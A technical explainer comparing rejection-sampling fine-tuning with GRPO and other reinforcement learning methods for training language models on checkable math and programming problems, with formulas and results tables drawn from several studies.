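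*Beyond Human Data* repeated the loop on harder tasks with larger models, from Google's PaLM 2 family. It used 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. Models trained on their own correct solutions did better than models trained on human-written ones, and the gains grew with model size. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems. Each round restarted from the base model, which worked about as well on the target task as continuing from the previous round's model, and much better on other tasks.

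Havrilla and colleagues compared this kind of filtering with PPO in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their filtering method sampled each training question 96 times at a temperature of 1.0. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that it performed about as well as PPO or better. In AlpacaFarm, however, PPO clearly beat a single round of filtering on open-ended requests.

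### How GRPO works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has since become a standard algorithm for checkable tasks. DeepSeek developed it in 2024 and later used it to train DeepSeek-R1. It uses PPO's clipping and can include a KL penalty, but it has no value model. To estimate what reward to expect on a prompt, it samples a group of $n$ answers and averages their rewards. Every token of answer $i$ then gets the advantage

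$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

Suppose a model gives four answers to a problem and only the first is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, so it makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. Filtering trains on the correct answer with a weight of 1 and discards the rest. The table gives the weights for every possible group of four.

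| Correct answers out of four | Filtering, each correct answer | GRPO, each correct answer | GRPO, each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to train on | none to train on | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | no wrong answers |

With either method, the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. When all the answers are correct, the model learns from them with filtering but not with GRPO. With GRPO, the model therefore learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong answers, which very hard prompts rarely produce. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only 34% of the time.

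Qin and Springenberg's argument that filtering is a form of reinforcement learning has a simpler version for rewards of 1 and 0, which Zelikman and colleagues gave in 2022. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)] = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big].$$

The wrong answers drop out, which leaves the SFT gradient on the correct ones.

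Subtracting the group's mean changes this less than the negative numbers in the table suggest. The answers in a group are independent samples, and the SFT gradient averages zero over a model's own answers. The reward of one answer therefore has no effect, on average, on the update from another. Only an answer's own share of the mean, $r_i/n$, makes a difference:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)\big] = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_i\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i)\big].$$

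With groups of four, GRPO's average update for a prompt, before dividing by the standard deviation, is three quarters the size of the filtering update and points in the same direction. The wrong answers mainly reduce the noise in that update. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the model solves rarely or nearly always. These results hold only for answers sampled from the current model at a temperature of 1.

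### A near tie with 860,000 problems

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares filtering with several reinforcement learning algorithms on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. The team included RAFT's two lead authors. In each iteration, the current model gave four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and the researchers trained it on the results. They tuned the settings of every method. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers sampled per question.

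| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| DPO, repeated with new samples | 48.8% | not tested |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE, with rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT here means filtering that keeps every correct answer. RAFT++ replaces the plain SFT objective with PPO's clipped objective and gives each token an advantage of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

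On the Qwen model, plain filtering (RAFT) did as well as PPO, and RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so a difference that small means little. The 3.8-point gap between RAFT and RAFT++ is more informative, because both methods learn only from correct answers. Adding PPO's probability ratio without the clip did worse than plain RAFT, so the gain depended on the clip, which limits step size.

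RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO eventually overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO, so the model tried fewer different solutions and had less to learn from. When training the Llama model, they then let token probabilities rise by up to 28% per batch instead of 20%. Entropy stayed higher, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

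Easy problems may contribute to this loss. When all four sampled answers are correct, GRPO doesn't change the model, but RAFT++ still makes those answers more likely and equally good solutions that weren't sampled less likely.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which shares several researchers with the earlier study, repeated the comparison on five benchmarks. RAFT++ and GRPO tied at 49.1% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and GRPO led 38.1% to 36.4% on the 1.5-billion-parameter version. GRPO was also slightly ahead on the small Llama model, so filtering may fall a little further behind on weaker models, though three models are too few to be sure.

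### A clear gap with 100 problems

In October 2026, Chaudhry published a comparison with a very different result. The problems apply a series of operations to a range of integers. For example, the model might have to take the even numbers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the median. Chaudhry used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B-Base on one of three problem sets: 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, or the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved in one to seven of eight attempts.

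For filtering, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per problem once from the base model and trained on all the distinct correct ones for several epochs. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each using eight new answers to each of eight problems. On the 100-problem sets, each method therefore used 19,200 samples. Chaudhry searched nine combinations of settings for filtering on each problem set and took GRPO's settings almost unchanged from earlier work, which should have favored filtering. Each method ran with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on 300 new problems, on which the base model scored 67.3%.

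| Training problems | Filtering | GRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 selected | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Filtering hardly improved on the base model, and most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the hardest third of the test, the base model scored 29%, the filtered models between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models between 41% and 58%.

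For these scores, the model always chose the most probable token. The gap was larger when Chaudhry sampled answers at a temperature of 1, where filtering raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54% and GRPO raised it to between 70% and 77%. Filtering's gain could even come from format, because a model trained with GRPO in a control run reached 60% when any answer that clearly stated a final result within the length limit was rewarded, right or wrong.

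The GRPO models wrote longer answers and hit the length limit more often, which counted as a mistake. The limit doesn't explain GRPO's lead, which would still be 6.0 to 7.8 points if every answer that hit the limit counted as correct for the filtering models and wrong for the GRPO models. On a separate set of much longer problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers hit the limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion about how well either method generalizes to them.

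Chaudhry also ran three rounds of filtering on the 73 selected problems, sampling each time from the newest model. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The gain is uncertain, because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change accuracy by 2.3 points. But at a temperature of 1, filtering recovered nearly the same share, 7.3 of 25.1 points.

### Why the two results differ

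The results of the two experiments differ more than their main figures suggest. Xiong and colleagues found that filtering trailed GRPO by at most 4 points in accuracy on sampled answers. In Chaudhry's experiment, it trailed by 17 to 25 points on the same measure.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably how often filtering used new samples. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current model in every iteration, so filtering stayed close to the policy gradient, where its average update has nearly the same direction as GRPO's. Chaudhry's filter used one set of samples from the base model, or three sets in the repeated version, while GRPO drew new samples 300 times. Chaudhry didn't test filtering with new samples at every step, so the two studies' results don't contradict each other.

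The number of problems matters too. At 1,024 problems per iteration, 300 iterations would use about 307,000 of the 860,000 problems, so training would rarely repeat one. On Chaudhry's mixed set, the filter kept about 84 answers to each solvable problem, and training went through them four times. A model can lower its loss on such data by memorizing the problems. GRPO also used each problem about 24 times, but it sampled new answers each time and stopped learning from a problem once all eight answers were correct. The share of groups that gave no signal rose from 26% to 29% early in training to 61% to 70% by the end.

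Chaudhry also suggests that filtering suffered because it had no cap on the number of answers per problem. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training answers. This can't be the whole explanation, since Xiong and colleagues also kept every correct answer and so favored easy problems. But their imbalance would shrink as the model improved and solved more hard problems, while a fixed pool stays unbalanced.

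### Selecting prompts

Filtering did not catch up with GRPO when it trained only on problems that were neither too easy nor too hard. Chaudhry had predicted before training that it would, if GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores prompts outside that range. Filtering scored 2.7 points lower with the 73 selected problems than with the full mixed set, a difference too small to show that selection does harm. Chaudhry notes a contrary result from Lu and colleagues (2026), who found that SFT on examples selected by difficulty could beat GRPO on unfamiliar data in models that process images.

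Xiong and colleagues credit much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to prompt selection. When they removed problems with no correct answers from REINFORCE's training, its reward rose substantially. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added little. But their version of REINFORCE gave wrong answers a reward of −1, so when all four answers to a problem were wrong, training made them less likely without favoring any other answer. Filtering already excludes such problems, so the test explains why GRPO beats that form of REINFORCE but has little bearing on why it might beat filtering.

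Developers can also sample more answers to hard problems. Yao and colleagues derive the allocation that makes the estimated gradient least noisy. For a problem with success rate $p_i$ and a typical gradient size of $G_i$, the number of samples should be proportional to

$$\frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

With equal gradients, a problem that the model solves 4% of the time gets five times as many samples as one it always solves. In practice, a correction gives few samples to problems the model almost never solves. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this allocation raised RAFT++ from 36.4% to 39.6%, above ordinary GRPO. But it also raised GRPO to 40.4%, so GRPO stayed ahead. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it sped up training but barely changed the final accuracy.

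### Learning from wrong answers

Training a model to avoid wrong answers can help it keep several correct methods. Suppose it uses one correct method 30% of the time, another 10%, and a wrong method 60%. If training halves the wrong method's share and the others grow in proportion, the correct methods rise to 52.5% and 17.5%. If training instead directly raises the probability of the common correct method, the rare correct method becomes less likely along with the wrong one.

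According to Chaudhry, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects. Reinforcing only correct answers improved a model's single attempts but lowered its chance of success over many attempts. Penalizing only wrong answers often matched GRPO. Samineni and colleagues (2025) argue that, under the usual assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated filtered SFT, and they report similar performance from such training. But their version also learns from wrong answers, so it doesn't show that developers can discard them.

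Not every wrong answer is informative. A solution may have nine correct steps and one slip, and penalizing the final answer makes the tokens of all ten steps less likely. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this may be why REINFORCE did worse than plain filtering on the Llama model. The evidence that wrong answers help is therefore fairly good when training compares them with correct answers to the same prompt, and weaker when it penalizes all of them equally.

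In Chaudhry's experiment, fresher samples account for roughly 30% of the gap. The other 70% is the combined effect of learning from wrong answers, comparing answers within groups, sampling far more often, using a higher learning rate and drawing more samples. No run separated these effects.

### Reliability and new abilities

The usual measure of success over many attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, researchers estimate it as

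$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ that contain no correct answer. A problem that a model solves 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of about 96%.

Chaudhry's base model had a pass@64 of 98.0% on 100 problems, and no trained model did better. The GRPO models reached about 96% to 97% and the filtered models 94% to 97%, which are small differences for a test of that size. GRPO had made the model reliable on problems it previously solved only occasionally. Chaudhry cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who also hold that this kind of reinforcement learning sharpens what a base model can already do. However, the base model's score may overstate its ability, since every answer is a single integer and a model with 64 attempts can guess some answers by luck.

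Training can also improve the methods a model already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve problems in an invented number system. After SFT on two methods, working forward from the starting value and working backward from the result, the model picked between them at random. GRPO training on longer problems soon taught it which method suited which kind of problem, and its accuracy on long problems rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. The accuracy of a model that had learned only to work forward went from 57.0% to 58.3%.

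A model that knew only the backward method also improved, from 38.9% to 96.0%, on the long problems that suit that method, but only when the training problems were longer than those in SFT. GRPO never produced a method that SFT hadn't taught. Krishnamurthy and colleagues don't compare GRPO with filtering, which also depends on what the model can already sometimes do.

### Filtering inside reinforcement learning pipelines

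In the first reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek used GRPO on problems with checkable answers, which it verified with rules instead of a neural reward model. Once that stage leveled off, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the correct ones, and removed reasoning that was hard to read or mixed languages. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, according to DeepSeek's report. The company added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions, and trained its base model on the combined set for two epochs. It then continued reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

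In this pipeline, reinforcement learning develops the model's reasoning, and filtering turns the model's outputs into a dataset. Developers can clean that dataset, mix it with examples of other skills and use it to train a new copy of the base model. DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune smaller Qwen and Llama models without reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning algorithms have also adopted prompt filters. DAPO, an open system from 2025, samples extra prompts and drops those whose answers are all right or all wrong. Xiong and colleagues applied the same rule to REINFORCE and got 56.4% on the Qwen model. This was practically the same as GRPO's result, and the trained model stayed closer to the starting model.

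Some researchers still use filtering as the main training method. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen3.5 models to use tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter. The training program samples eight attempts at each task, trains the model on the verified successes, and samples again from the updated model. The loss covers only the tokens the model wrote, not search results or program output. Between periods of training, another program revises the harness, the code around the model that sets its prompts, tool formats and stopping rules.

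On competition mathematics, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% with filtering alone, 0.4% with harness changes alone, and 24.8% when the two alternated. Much of what the model learned from filtering was to finish within the length limit, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 96% to 31%. Kim and colleagues describe filtering as simpler and more stable than policy gradient methods, but they used it for every weight update in these comparisons, so the results don't show whether GRPO would have done better.
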